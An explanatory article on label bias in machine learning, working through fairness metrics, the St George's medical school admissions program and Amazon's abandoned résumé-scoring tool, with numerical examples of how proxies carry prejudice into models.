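# Bias Inherited from Human Labels and Past Decisions: Amazon's Recruiting Tool and Gender in Machine Translation

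## What does it mean for a training label to be biased?

In machine learning, inherited bias is a system's tendency to treat groups of people unequally because it learned from people who did so. Developers often train a program to reproduce what people have decided, rated or written, and the program can reproduce their prejudices too. The most commonly cited example is a résumé-scoring tool that Amazon developed and abandoned, which marked down applications containing the word "women's". Similarly, many machine translation systems make a doctor male and a nurse female when the original sentence doesn't specify their sex.

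Suppose a company has kept ten years of job applications, each marked "hire" or "reject" by a manager. A developer can use them to train a model by supervised learning, in which the model learns to predict the label, the answer that comes with each training example. Here the label is the manager's decision. The developer turns every résumé into features, which are measurable facts such as years of experience, degree subject or the words on the page. The model is a formula with adjustable weights, in the simplest case one per feature. Training computes a score for each old résumé, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, repeating these steps until further changes barely reduce it. The finished formula then scores résumés that no manager has read.

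The company wants to predict ability to do the job, which is the target, but that procedure uses the manager's decision in its place. Companies accept this substitute because the target is hard to observe. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that "success" in a job is ambiguous, and that an employer typically observes it only in the people it hired. Because the managers' decisions stand in for ability, training keeps whatever weights bring the scores closer to those decisions, whether the managers were responding to skill or to sex.

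### Label bias and random error

Label bias is a systematic gap between label and target that differs between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, write it as an inequality. Let $Y^*$ be the target, $\tilde{Y}$ the recorded label and $G$ the group a person belongs to. The labels are biased if, for some group $g_0$,

$$P(Y^* = \tilde{Y} \mid G = g_0) \neq P(Y^* = \tilde{Y} \mid G \neq g_0)$$

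A training label is biased when it is right more often for one group than for everyone else. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group can do it. Past managers marked "hire" for all 50 men who could do the job but only 30 of the 50 women who could, and they rejected everyone who couldn't. A model then reproduces their decisions perfectly.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
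| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job (target) | 50 | 50 |
| Marked "hire" by past managers (label) | 50 | 30 |
| Selected by the model | 50 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share of able applicants selected | 100% | 60% |
| Share of those marked "hire" selected | 100% | 100% |

The labels are right for all 100 men and for 80 of the 100 women. If the managers had been careless instead of prejudiced, and had overlooked ten able men and ten able women, the file would still contain 20 wrong labels. But an applicant's sex would no longer help to predict which labels were wrong, so there would be no rule about sex for the model to learn. Random errors make the model's estimates less precise, which a larger file can correct, whereas a larger file of prejudiced decisions makes the model reproduce the prejudice more precisely.

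The inequality misses some cases of label bias. If managers had wrongly accepted 20 men and wrongly rejected 20 women, the labels would be right for 80% of each group and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. Li and colleagues also define label bias in words, as a systematic mismatch whose underlying relationship differs across groups. That definition is the better guide because it covers this case.

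Such a gap can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Li and colleagues distinguish labels that record the wrong thing, labels that record the right thing badly, and labels that reflect human judgement. Their example of the first is an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of their needs. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, record the right thing badly. They missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. In hiring, labels usually combine these faults. A promotion, for example, is an imperfect sign of skill and also reflects a manager's judgement.

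### Measuring unequal treatment

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* uses left-handedness to explain why some traits get this status: one employer's dislike of left-handed people would be an oddity, but if left-handed people lost opportunities everywhere, handedness would also deserve special concern. A proxy is a feature that reveals a protected attribute without naming it, as a first name or attendance at a women's college can. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) adds that features can reveal the attribute in combination, as a browsing history does, which is why deleting the "sex" column seldom keeps information about sex from a model.

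The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Demographic parity holds when selection rates are equal across groups, so the usual measure of its failure is a subtraction:

$$P(\text{selected} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman})$$

In the table, this difference is 20 percentage points. US practice often uses a ratio instead. Under the four-fifths rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* traces the rule to federal guidelines of 1978. The women's rate in the table is 60% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold.

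Equal opportunity asks for something else: that those who deserve the favourable decision receive it at equal rates in every group.

$$P(\text{selected} \mid \text{deserving man}) - P(\text{selected} \mid \text{deserving woman})$$

If "deserving" means able to do the job, the gap in the table is 40 points. But the company's file records the managers' decisions, not ability. If the company uses those decisions to determine who was deserving, the gap is zero and the model passes. The file would look exactly the same if only 30 of the women had been able and the managers had judged everyone correctly. In that case, the model would satisfy equal opportunity and fail only demographic parity. This is why Li and colleagues insist that nobody can establish label bias without some knowledge of the target from outside the data.

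### Three meanings of "biased data"

People call data biased when the labels are prejudiced, when a group has too few examples, or when the data accurately record an unequal world. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) classifies these as measurement bias (faults in choosing and measuring features and labels), representation bias (faults in sampling), and historical bias (a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model should reflect).

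The managers in the table produced prejudiced labels when they rejected able women. In machine translation, the label is a human translator's version of the sentence. If a translator turns "The surgeon finished her shift" into the Spanish "El cirujano terminó su turno", the translation makes the surgeon a man, and a system trained on that pair learns from a wrong answer.

Training data can contain too few examples even if every label is correct. A company that has had 30 female applicants in ten years may have judged all 30 fairly and still have too little data for a system to learn how to recognize ability in, say, a career with a long break. Similarly, a collection of correct translations may contain "la cirujana", the Spanish for a female surgeon, so rarely that a system hardly learns to produce it.

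Accurate records are harder to classify as biased or unbiased. Li and colleagues discuss the Adult dataset, which contains 1994 US census records in which about a third of the men but only a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000. The records are accurate about income, but they become biased labels if an employer uses salary as a measure of skill. Similarly, a translation system may learn from news reports in which every pronoun is correct and most surgeons are men. When it translates a Turkish sentence that refers to a surgeon as "o", a pronoun that marks no gender, it must still choose an English pronoun, and "he" is the more common pronoun for surgeons in those reports.

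Whether such a record counts as biased depends on a belief about the world that more census records would not settle. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as occurring when a variable relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". Someone who thinks the recorded differences reflect real and legitimate ones will find no bias in the census file, while someone who thinks the groups had equal potential will find a great deal.

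Collecting more data about a neglected group, the popular remedy for bias, can fix a shortage of examples but doesn't correct prejudiced labels. Ceccon and colleagues compared the two faults directly by damaging the training portions of seven datasets and testing the resulting models on undamaged portions. In the Adult data, the equal-opportunity gap between men and women started at 0.08, out of a maximum of 1. Deleting 80% of the women from the training data left the gap at 0.09, and deleting all of them raised it to 0.21. Changing the labels of one in five high-earning women to "low" also produced a gap of 0.21, and changing four in five produced 0.52. A set of chest X-rays showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.06 when every woman was deleted and 0.48 when every positive label among the women was flipped.

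In a dataset on reoffending and another on employment, even total mislabelling made no significant difference to the gap. In both, the remaining features revealed group membership only weakly. The paper also suggests that when labels are mildly biased, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. The evidence for this is weaker, because in most of the datasets the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The "undamaged" test labels were also just the original ones, which were assumed to be correct. Still, the main contrast is large, and it goes against the common assumption that unfair models mostly result from people missing from the training data.

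Li and colleagues tested the remedy for missing examples, collecting more data, on biased labels. They simulated a target for the Adult data by relabelling women until both sexes had equal rates of success. Then they had an algorithm acquire up to 200 of the original labels one at a time, choosing people partly to reduce the gap between men and women. When they scored the model against the recorded incomes, it was more accurate for women, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. But against the simulated target, the model was less accurate for women from the start, and each batch of new data made this worse.

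### St George's Hospital Medical School

Decades before Amazon's tool, St George's, a London medical school, screened applicants with a program fitted to prejudiced decisions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's assessors rejected three-quarters of some 2,500 applicants a year on the written form alone. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, set out to automate that work, hoping also to make it more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote rules to match, and kept adjusting them. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

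That correlation convinced the school's administrators that the program could replace people. Like the last row of the table, it measured agreement with the labels, and it would have been the same for a panel that marked down able women as for a fair one.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, the later inquiry found that a non-European name alone could bring a 15-point penalty, and that women were penalized three points on average. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls walking in on an administrator using the program in November 1986 and asking him to enter one applicant in two ways. Lower scores were better, and the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum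 of the two penalties. This is only one applicant, recalled 34 years later, but the match makes both accounts more credible.

Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, senior lecturers at the school, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission found St George's guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions and published its report on 25 February 1988. A ministerial answer in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the school accepted the allegations as proven. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin. They stressed that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...". The Commission decided not to issue a formal non-discrimination notice, and the school offered places to three people it had rejected.

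Some evidence suggests that the panel's gradings had departed from merit. Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out* that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places after exam results, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. These applicants had the grades but got in outside the normal selection process. Their presence also hid the problem, because 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, a higher share than at most London medical schools, and Westminster had only 5%.

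A person wrote the rules of Franglen's program and tuned them by hand, so it was not machine learning in today's sense, where an algorithm finds its own weights. Like an algorithm trained on past decisions, it was judged by how closely it matched them. But because its rules were written by hand, an investigator could read the penalties for race and sex directly.

Isley and colleagues in effect ran a modern version, adding the prejudice themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's course in public policy from the 2025–26 cycle and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. Then they altered the scores by random amounts that averaged *b* points, upwards for men and downwards for women. At *b* = 0 this is pure random error, and above zero it is label bias. They trained models on the altered scores and admitted the top 20%. By *b* = 2.5, a five-point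 gap between men and women of equal merit, the share of women in the class had dropped to almost zero, and the average true score of the class had fallen too. Five points is a large gap when most applicants score between 10 and 17, and the real scores showed no significant gender gap once the researchers adjusted for qualifications. Unlike Franglen's model, these models were not given the applicants' sex, but they could still penalise women because names, pronouns and subtler traces in the applicants' documents revealed it.

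## What happened with Amazon's recruiting tool?

Almost everything the public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters news story, whereas an investigator could read the penalties in St George's program directly. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project, all of whom asked for anonymity. They said the tool marked down women and was bad at finding qualified people. The tool became famous for its bias, but its failure to find qualified people seems to have mattered at least as much in Amazon's decision to give it up.

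### The models and their scores

Amazon started the project in 2014, shortly before a hiring spree. Its workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and October 2018, to 575,700. The project's team, based in Amazon's Edinburgh engineering hub, grew to about a dozen people. Dastin describes the programs both as reviewing applicants' résumés and as crawling the web for people worth recruiting. "Everyone wanted this holy grail," one of his five sources said, meaning a program that would take in 100 résumés and return the best five. Some of the sources recalled that the tool gave candidates one to five stars, much as Amazon's customers rate products.

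The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men. The models learned to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, but gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write various kinds of computer code. This is normal for supervised learning, because if nearly every résumé mentions programming, the word can't help distinguish one applicant from another. Training then shifts the weight to other words, including some with little bearing on the job.

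By 2015 Amazon had realized that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. Only one of the five sources is cited as saying that the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", so the evidence for this is thinner.

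Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to "women's" and the college names. The sources said this was no guarantee against the models finding other ways to sort candidates that could prove discriminatory. Someone might worry about this because an engineer listing words that reveal an applicant's sex would be unlikely to think of a verb like "captured". But Dastin doesn't report that the team found a new proxy after the edits, so this may not have happened. The sources said Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project.

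### Recommendations close to random

According to the sources, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs because of problems with the underlying data, which gave the executives another reason to lose hope. Dastin writes that the technology was "returning results almost at random" when Amazon shut the project down.

Amazon's own explanation matches this. In Vice's *Amazon Pulled the Plug on an AI Recruitment Tool That Was Biased*, a company spokesperson confirmed that the program had existed and said that Amazon discovered the bias in 2015 but cancelled the project later, because it did not return strong enough candidates. The headline of Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) attributes the cancellation to bias, but the article lists "many reasons", including that the tool never returned strong candidates.

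Amazon had an interest in this explanation, since a useless tool is less embarrassing than a discriminatory one. Recruiter doesn't name its informant, who may also have been an Amazon spokesperson, so the two articles might not be independent. But the people who told Reuters about the bias had no obvious reason to protect the company, and they described the same failure. Amazon would probably have abandoned the tool even if it had treated men and women equally. It's much harder to say whether Amazon would have abandoned an effective tool that marked down women.

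Dastin doesn't explain what was wrong with the data, but two features of the design could have produced poor recommendations. First, most people who apply for a developer's job can program, so a model trained on their résumés learns to give programming little weight. If the team then used that model to score people found on the web, many of whom couldn't program at all, it would have had little basis for ranking the programmers higher. Second, the team split the data into 500 parts, so a model for one kind of job in one location may have had only a few hundred résumés to learn from. With so few résumés and 50,000 terms, many terms would have matched the labels by coincidence. Both explanations are guesses, though each fits what the sources described.

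Either way, the tool imitated human judgement much less accurately than the program at St George's, whose gradings closely matched the selection panel's. If Amazon's models had reproduced the managers' decisions that closely, they should have learned the managers' idea of a qualified candidate along with any prejudice.

The tool's rankings could have been random with respect to skill and still favoured men. But if they were close to random in every respect, the tool would have recommended women roughly in proportion to their share of the applicant pool, and the penalty on the word "women's" would have changed few results. Selection rates for men and women would show which of these happened, but neither Amazon nor the sources gave any. They also didn't disclose how many stars an applicant lost for the word, or how many of the 500 models contained the penalty.

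### Whether recruiters used the tool

Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates".

This denial was not in the first version of the story. In Arab News' copy, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Amazon declined to comment on the tool and said only that it is committed to workplace diversity and equality. Dastin's updated version included the denial and noted that Amazon did not elaborate on it or dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. The spokesperson who wrote to Vice said that Amazon had used the system only in a trial and developmental phase, never independently, and had never rolled it out to a larger group. Vice added the flat denial to its article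 on 12 October.

The accounts are compatible if "evaluate" has a narrow meaning. A recruiter could have taken a list of names from the tool and then assessed each person by hand, looking at the recommendations without using the tool to evaluate anyone. "Never independently" is also close to the sources' statement that recruiters never relied solely on the rankings.

But a tool used in this way can still do harm. A low score might have kept a woman off the recruiter's list, and a careful assessment of the people on it would not have helped her. If the recruiters were looking for people to approach, she may not have applied, so she would have had no rejection to complain about. Neither Amazon nor the sources identified anyone who lost an interview or a job because of the tool. Amazon's denial implies that nobody did, but the sources' account leaves it possible.

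### Prejudiced managers or too few women?

Dastin attributes the models' bias towards men to the résumés, most of which came from men, and he calls this a reflection of male dominance across the industry. Many people instead cite the case as an example of prejudiced hiring decisions passing into a model. They assume that Amazon's managers had favoured men and that the models learned to do the same, but Dastin reports nothing about how managers had treated the women who applied.

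Choosing between these readings would require knowing which label the models learned to predict, which is not public. The label could have been whether Amazon hired the applicant, whether it interviewed them, or how well they later did in the job. The models might also have had no such label and just searched for people who resembled Amazon's existing employees.

A hypothetical company has had 1,000 applicants, 900 men and 100 women, and its managers hire one man in ten. A fifth of the women mention something like a women's chess club, and none of the men do. One of the simplest ways to weigh a word is to divide how common it is among hired applicants by how common it is among rejected ones. If the result is below 1, the word counts against an applicant.

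| What the model compares | "Women's" among the good examples | "Women's" among the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hired and people rejected, with women hired at the same rate as men | 2 of 100 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1.0 |
| People hired and people rejected, with women hired at half the men's rate | 1 of 95 (1.1%) | 19 of 905 (2.1%) | 0.5 |
| People hired and 1,000 profiles from the web, a quarter of them women's, with women hired at the same rate as men | 2 of 100 (2%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 0.4 |

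When the managers hire both sexes at the same rate and the model compares the people they hired with the people they rejected, "women's" has no effect, even though nine in ten applicants are men. A mostly male applicant pool is therefore not enough to produce the penalty. If the managers hire women at half the men's rate, the model penalizes the word, and if the women were as able as the men, this is the label bias that the usual explanation describes. But the model also penalizes the word, slightly more heavily, when the managers hire both sexes at the same rate and the model compares the people they hired with profiles from the web, because women are scarcer among the company's employees than among the people in those profiles.

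A shortage of women can also produce a penalty by chance. Suppose only five applicants attended a certain women's college, and the managers fairly hire one applicant in ten. The probability that they reject all five is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, and a model might then treat the college as a bad sign. In the other 41% of cases, they hire at least one of the five, which is at least double the normal rate, and the model might treat the college as a good sign. Across 500 models, we would expect some of each.

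Dastin's sources mentioned only penalties. This is weak evidence against chance, because a team checking for discrimination would be more likely to notice and remember a penalty than a bonus. The preference for "executed" and "captured" is also inconclusive, because those verbs would be more common among the people Amazon hired if managers had favoured men, but also if the company had more men than the pool it was searching. The plan to crawl the web makes a comparison with outsiders plausible, but the sources also said the models learned from submitted résumés, which fits a comparison between successful and unsuccessful applicants at least as well.

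The two explanations require different fixes. If managers had been rejecting capable women, Amazon would have needed to correct the labels. If the problem came from comparing a mostly male workforce with a more mixed population, Amazon could have removed much of it by choosing a different comparison group, without changing any labels. The published facts are consistent with both explanations, so the case is weak evidence that Amazon's managers were prejudiced, though it is good evidence that a model can learn to mark down women from mostly male data. St George's is a better example of inherited prejudice because an official inquiry established that discrimination occurred there.

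### How the story changed in retelling

Several well-known retellings supply the missing label, but they differ on what it was. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) two days after the Reuters report, Goodman (2018) says the software learned from the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers. Dastin wrote of résumés submitted to the company, which would include those of people it turned down. Gizmodo's *Amazon’s Secret AI Hiring Tool Reportedly ‘Penalized’ Resumes With the Word ‘Women’s’* adds Amazon's "subsequent hiring practices" to the training data, which makes the label the company's decision. Ladders, a careers site, writes that the team wanted the AI to learn "good from bad hires", which suggests that the label was performance after hiring. Each is a reasonable guess, but none is in Dastin's report.

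Goodman's choice affects her argument. She writes that if software looks for résumés resembling those in its training data, "reproducing the demographics of the existing workforce is virtually guaranteed". That is roughly right for a tool that only searches for resemblance, even if nobody made an unfair decision. But she also describes hiring tools in general as "laundering" human bias through software, which fits better if people made biased decisions in the first place. Her reason is that such tools look for candidates similar to a group that some human has designated as desirable. However, a group can be mostly male because few women applied, so the designation need not be prejudiced.

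The ACLU article also describes the project's end differently. According to Goodman, Amazon "canned" the project a year after it began, when the discrimination became clear. In Dastin's account, Amazon knew about the bias by 2015, tried to correct it, and had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Goodman leaves out the unqualified candidates and the near-random results, so a reader of her article would conclude that Amazon gave up a working tool because it was unfair.

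Other outlets made the repair attempt sound more hopeless than Dastin's sources had. Fortune (2018) reported that the team decided it was "impossible" to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate, whereas Dastin's sources had said only that the edits offered no guarantee against this. Gizmodo called the 500 models 500 "iterations", after which the team still couldn't keep the tool from discriminating. This suggests 500 failed attempts to remove the bias, but Dastin had described separate models for different jobs and places.

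The largest change appears in *Automated Hiring at Amazon* (Wicks, Budd and colleagues, 2021), an openly fictionalized business-school teaching case. In it, the people hired through the tool perform exceptionally well, but almost all of them are men, so students have to weigh performance against equal treatment. Amazon doesn't appear to have faced that dilemma, since its tool was also bad at finding good candidates.

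### The successor

One of the people who spoke to Dastin said that Amazon was still using a "much-watered down version" of the tool for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said that the company had formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, "this time with a focus on diversity".

A leaked internal paper from 2021, obtained by the technology site Recode, described a more ambitious system that Amazon called Automated Applicant Evaluation. ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, summarizes Recode's account. The system compared applications with the résumés of current employees who were performing well and selected the ones that were similar. It was meant to predict who would succeed in certain corporate and warehouse jobs and send those people straight to an interview, without a recruiter's involvement. ERE treats the abandoned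 tool as an earlier version of the same technology. That may be true, but neither the passage ERE quotes from the paper nor Dastin's report about the new Edinburgh team establishes it.

The successor therefore had a known label, job performance. This is closer to the target than a hiring decision, because it reflects what happened after the person started work. But performance ratings can reflect managers' opinions, and Amazon had them only for people it had hired. If it had hired few women for a role, the system would have had few successful women to compare applicants with. Searching for people who resemble successful employees could then repeat the problem Goodman described.

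The paper reported that the model had "precision comparable to that of the manual process" and was "not evidencing adverse impact". Precision is the share of a model's selections that are correct. The quoted sentence doesn't specify what counted as correct. If it meant that a recruiter would have agreed, the figure measured agreement with human decisions, as the correlation at St George's did. "Adverse impact" is an American legal term for a selection process that puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage, and employers often check for it with the four-fifths rule. Passing such a test would be a real improvement on the first tool as the sources described it, but it would not establish equal opportunity.

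Amazon has since published an undated statement about its screening on its website, which doesn't mention the tool it abandoned. The company says that for some types of role it uses machine learning to move candidates forward before a recruiter has read their résumés. Recruiters review all the others, so the model can't reject an applicant by itself. This is a useful safeguard, but applicants who wait for a recruiter could still be at a disadvantage if the model's choices fill the available interviews first. Amazon also says that it monitors results by gender and race, and that successful candidates "tend to be more diverse when this tool is used", but it gives no figures for either sex.

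Amazon later reported that it had built technology to rate candidates' fit for a role during initial screening. It said that people who reached an interview with the technology's help were 24% more likely to get a positive outcome from their first round of interviews. If the comparison is sound, the technology has overcome the failure that made the first tool useless. But Amazon didn't explain how it made sure that the two groups were otherwise alike, and it didn't break the result down by sex.

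Amazon now also sells hiring technology to other employers. In April 2026, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), previewed a product that interviews and scores applicants, as announced in *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026). An AWS vice president quoted in TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent* said the company based the product on Amazon's own AI hiring systems and called the AI "less judgmental" than people. The product is for high-volume hiring in industries such as retail and logistics, not for the technical jobs on which the first tool failed. According to GeekWire, it removes names and résumés, so recruiters see only anonymized scores and interview transcripts.

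## How does prejudice in past decisions become a rule in a model?

Amazon never disclosed its labels, so nobody outside the company can trace how its models came to penalize the word "women's". In an invented example that is easier to follow, 1,000 men and 200 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. A committee accepts all 500 qualified men but rejects 40% of the 100 qualified women, along with everyone who isn't qualified. Its file now contains 500 men and 60 women marked "accept".

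The word "women's" appears on half of the women's résumés and on none of the men's. It is unrelated to merit, because 50 of the 100 women who use it are qualified, as are 50 of the 100 women who don't.

### How training turns rejections into a weight

A developer removes names and sex from the file and trains a logistic regression, one of the simplest models for yes-or-no labels. It works with odds, meaning the number of acceptances divided by the number of rejections. With a single feature, the model is

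$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = b + w\,x$$

where $x$ is 1 if the résumé contains "women's" and 0 if it doesn't. Training finds the values of $b$ and $w$ that make the committee's decisions most probable. With one yes-or-no feature, those values reproduce the acceptance rates in the file exactly, so we can find $w$ by counting.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
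| Résumés with "women's" (100 women) | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| Résumés without it (1,000 men, 100 women) | 530 | 570 | 0.93 |

The weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds:

$$w = \ln\frac{30/70}{530/570} \approx -0.77$$

The word cuts an applicant's odds by more than half. If the committee had treated women as it treated men, both odds would have been 1 and the weight would have been zero.

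The model's features did not include the applicants' sex. If sex had been the only feature, its weight would have been $\ln\frac{60/140}{500/500}$, or about −0.85, so the women who use the word receive nearly the full penalty. The other 100 women avoid it because their résumés lack the word and so look like men's on this feature.

Real models also have features that measure skill, but in this example adding them makes the word's weight more negative. Suppose the résumés show perfectly who is qualified. The committee rejects unqualified people whether or not they use the word, so only the qualified applicants now affect its weight. Before, including the unqualified applicants reduced the difference in odds between people who used the word and people who didn't. The committee accepted 30 of the 50 qualified applicants who used the word and 530 of the 550 who didn't, which gives odds of 1.5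 and 26.5 and a weight of −2.87.

This committee turns away a fixed share of qualified women. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, describe prejudice differently. They imagine decision-makers who want to be accurate, and who depart from the right answers only as far as a given amount of bias requires. If the bias is a gap in selection rates, their formula implies that

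$$\ln\frac{P(\text{label positive})}{P(\text{label negative})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{truly positive})}{P(\text{truly negative})} + a - c\,g$$

where $g$ is 1 for members of the disfavoured group and 0 for everyone else, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. Prejudice then subtracts the same amount from every member's log-odds, and a logistic regression can store that in a single weight. The fixed penalties in the St George's program had a similar form.

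The two descriptions differ in which women are harmed most. If prejudice halves every woman's odds, a woman with a 90% chance of deserving acceptance drops to 82%, while a woman with a 50% chance drops to 33%, so borderline candidates lose most. In the committee example, the best-qualified women are as likely to be turned away as any other qualified woman. Real committees could behave either way, and the difference matters once a company uses a cut-off to turn scores into decisions.

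### Colleges, hobbies and verbs

Amazon's engineers made their programs neutral to the word "women's". In the example, deleting the word removes its weight of −0.77. But the labels are still the committee's decisions, so training shifts the weight to other features that differ between men and women.

Suppose 20 of the women attended a women's college, and the committee accepted 6 of them. If the college is the model's only feature, it gets a weight of −0.73. Or suppose that 60% of the women and 30% of the men use the verb "organized", again regardless of merit. The committee accepted 186 and rejected 234 of the people who use it, and accepted 374 and rejected 406 of those who don't, so the verb on its own gets a weight of −0.15. That weight is small, but a résumé contains hundreds of words. If those words together reveal which applicants are women, their combined effect approaches the −0.85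 that the model would have given to sex.

In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) measured how much résumés reveal about an applicant's sex, using 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms. They matched each man with a woman of similar experience, education and skills, so that programs couldn't tell the sexes apart just because men and women had done different work. Then they trained programs to guess each applicant's sex, while removing more and more of the text. Each score below is the probability that a program, given a randomly chosen woman's résumé and a randomly chosen man's, rates the woman's as more likely to be a woman's. Random guessing would score 0.5.

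| Removed from the résumés | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.54 |

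Removing hobbies made no difference to the word-count program, and a program that could also use context and style recovered most of what the earlier deletions had hidden. In BigBird's results, the terms most typical of women included "Wellesley", a women's college, and "ballet", which the list of hobbies had evidently missed. "Eagle", "scout" and "forklift" were typical of men. Among verbs, "greeted", "volunteered" and "organized" were typical of women, and "inspected", "founded" and "overhauled" of men. "Executed" and "captured", the verbs in the Amazon story, were not among the 20 most typical of men. The verbs that reveal sex may differ between employers' files, which would make a fixed list of banned words even less useful.

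Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a program to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They could lower the score for guessing sex to about 0.7 before the callback predictions got worse. Lowering it further meant deleting words that helped to predict callbacks. But callbacks are human decisions, so if the firms' recruiters favoured one sex, some of the accuracy was lost because the program copied that preference less closely. The final score of 0.54 probably understates how well a program could still guess sex, because the researchers didn't retrain BigBird after deleting the terms it relied on most, and a retrained program might have found others.

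Newer language models can pick up such clues without training on an employer's files. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering typical of different groups. Models asked to identify the applicant's gender scored between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. They identified gender from hobbies and activities, but ethnicity almost entirely from the languages listed. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped clues, such as building custom PCs on men's résumés and baking pastries on women's, so an ordinary résumé would probably reveal less.

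### When removing the protected attribute helps

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls the policy of ignoring sex or race "fairness through blindness". The policy fails because other features contain the same information, a problem the paper calls "redundant encoding". One example is redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there. A bank can still do this by postcode after deleting race from its files.

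Hiding an attribute from a model works if nothing else in the file reveals it. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Bias in Multimodal AI* with 24,000 invented applicants. They scored each one on merits such as education and experience, lowered the women's scores, and trained small neural networks on the resulting scores. They then measured the difference between the predicted scores of men and women, with zero meaning that the two distributions were identical. The difference was 0.45 for a network that was given each applicant's sex. It nearly vanished without that information, because the researchers had made sure that no other feature was related to sex. It rose to 0.17 when they added a numerical summary of the applicant's photograph, even though the face-recognition network that produced the summary had not been trained to recognize sex.

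The blind network was also the worst at predicting the scores it was trained on. A developer who chose among the three networks by accuracy on the lowered scores would have discarded the only fair one.

In the committee example, a model that could recognize skill but could not infer sex would give every qualified applicant the same chance of acceptance, 560 in 600. The prejudice would still lower the predictions slightly, but equally for men and women. Ceccon and colleagues found something like this in their employment data, where the proxies are weak. As they flipped more labels in the disadvantaged group, their model found fewer of the deserving people in both groups. In the Adult census data, where the other features reveal sex almost perfectly, this happened only to women. As the researchers deleted the most revealing features one by one, flipping labels widened the gap between men and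 women less and less.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) used short biographies of the same invented applicants to test nine embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that another model can use. A classifier identified gender correctly from the original biographies at least 97% of the time. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, it was still right 75–80% of the time.

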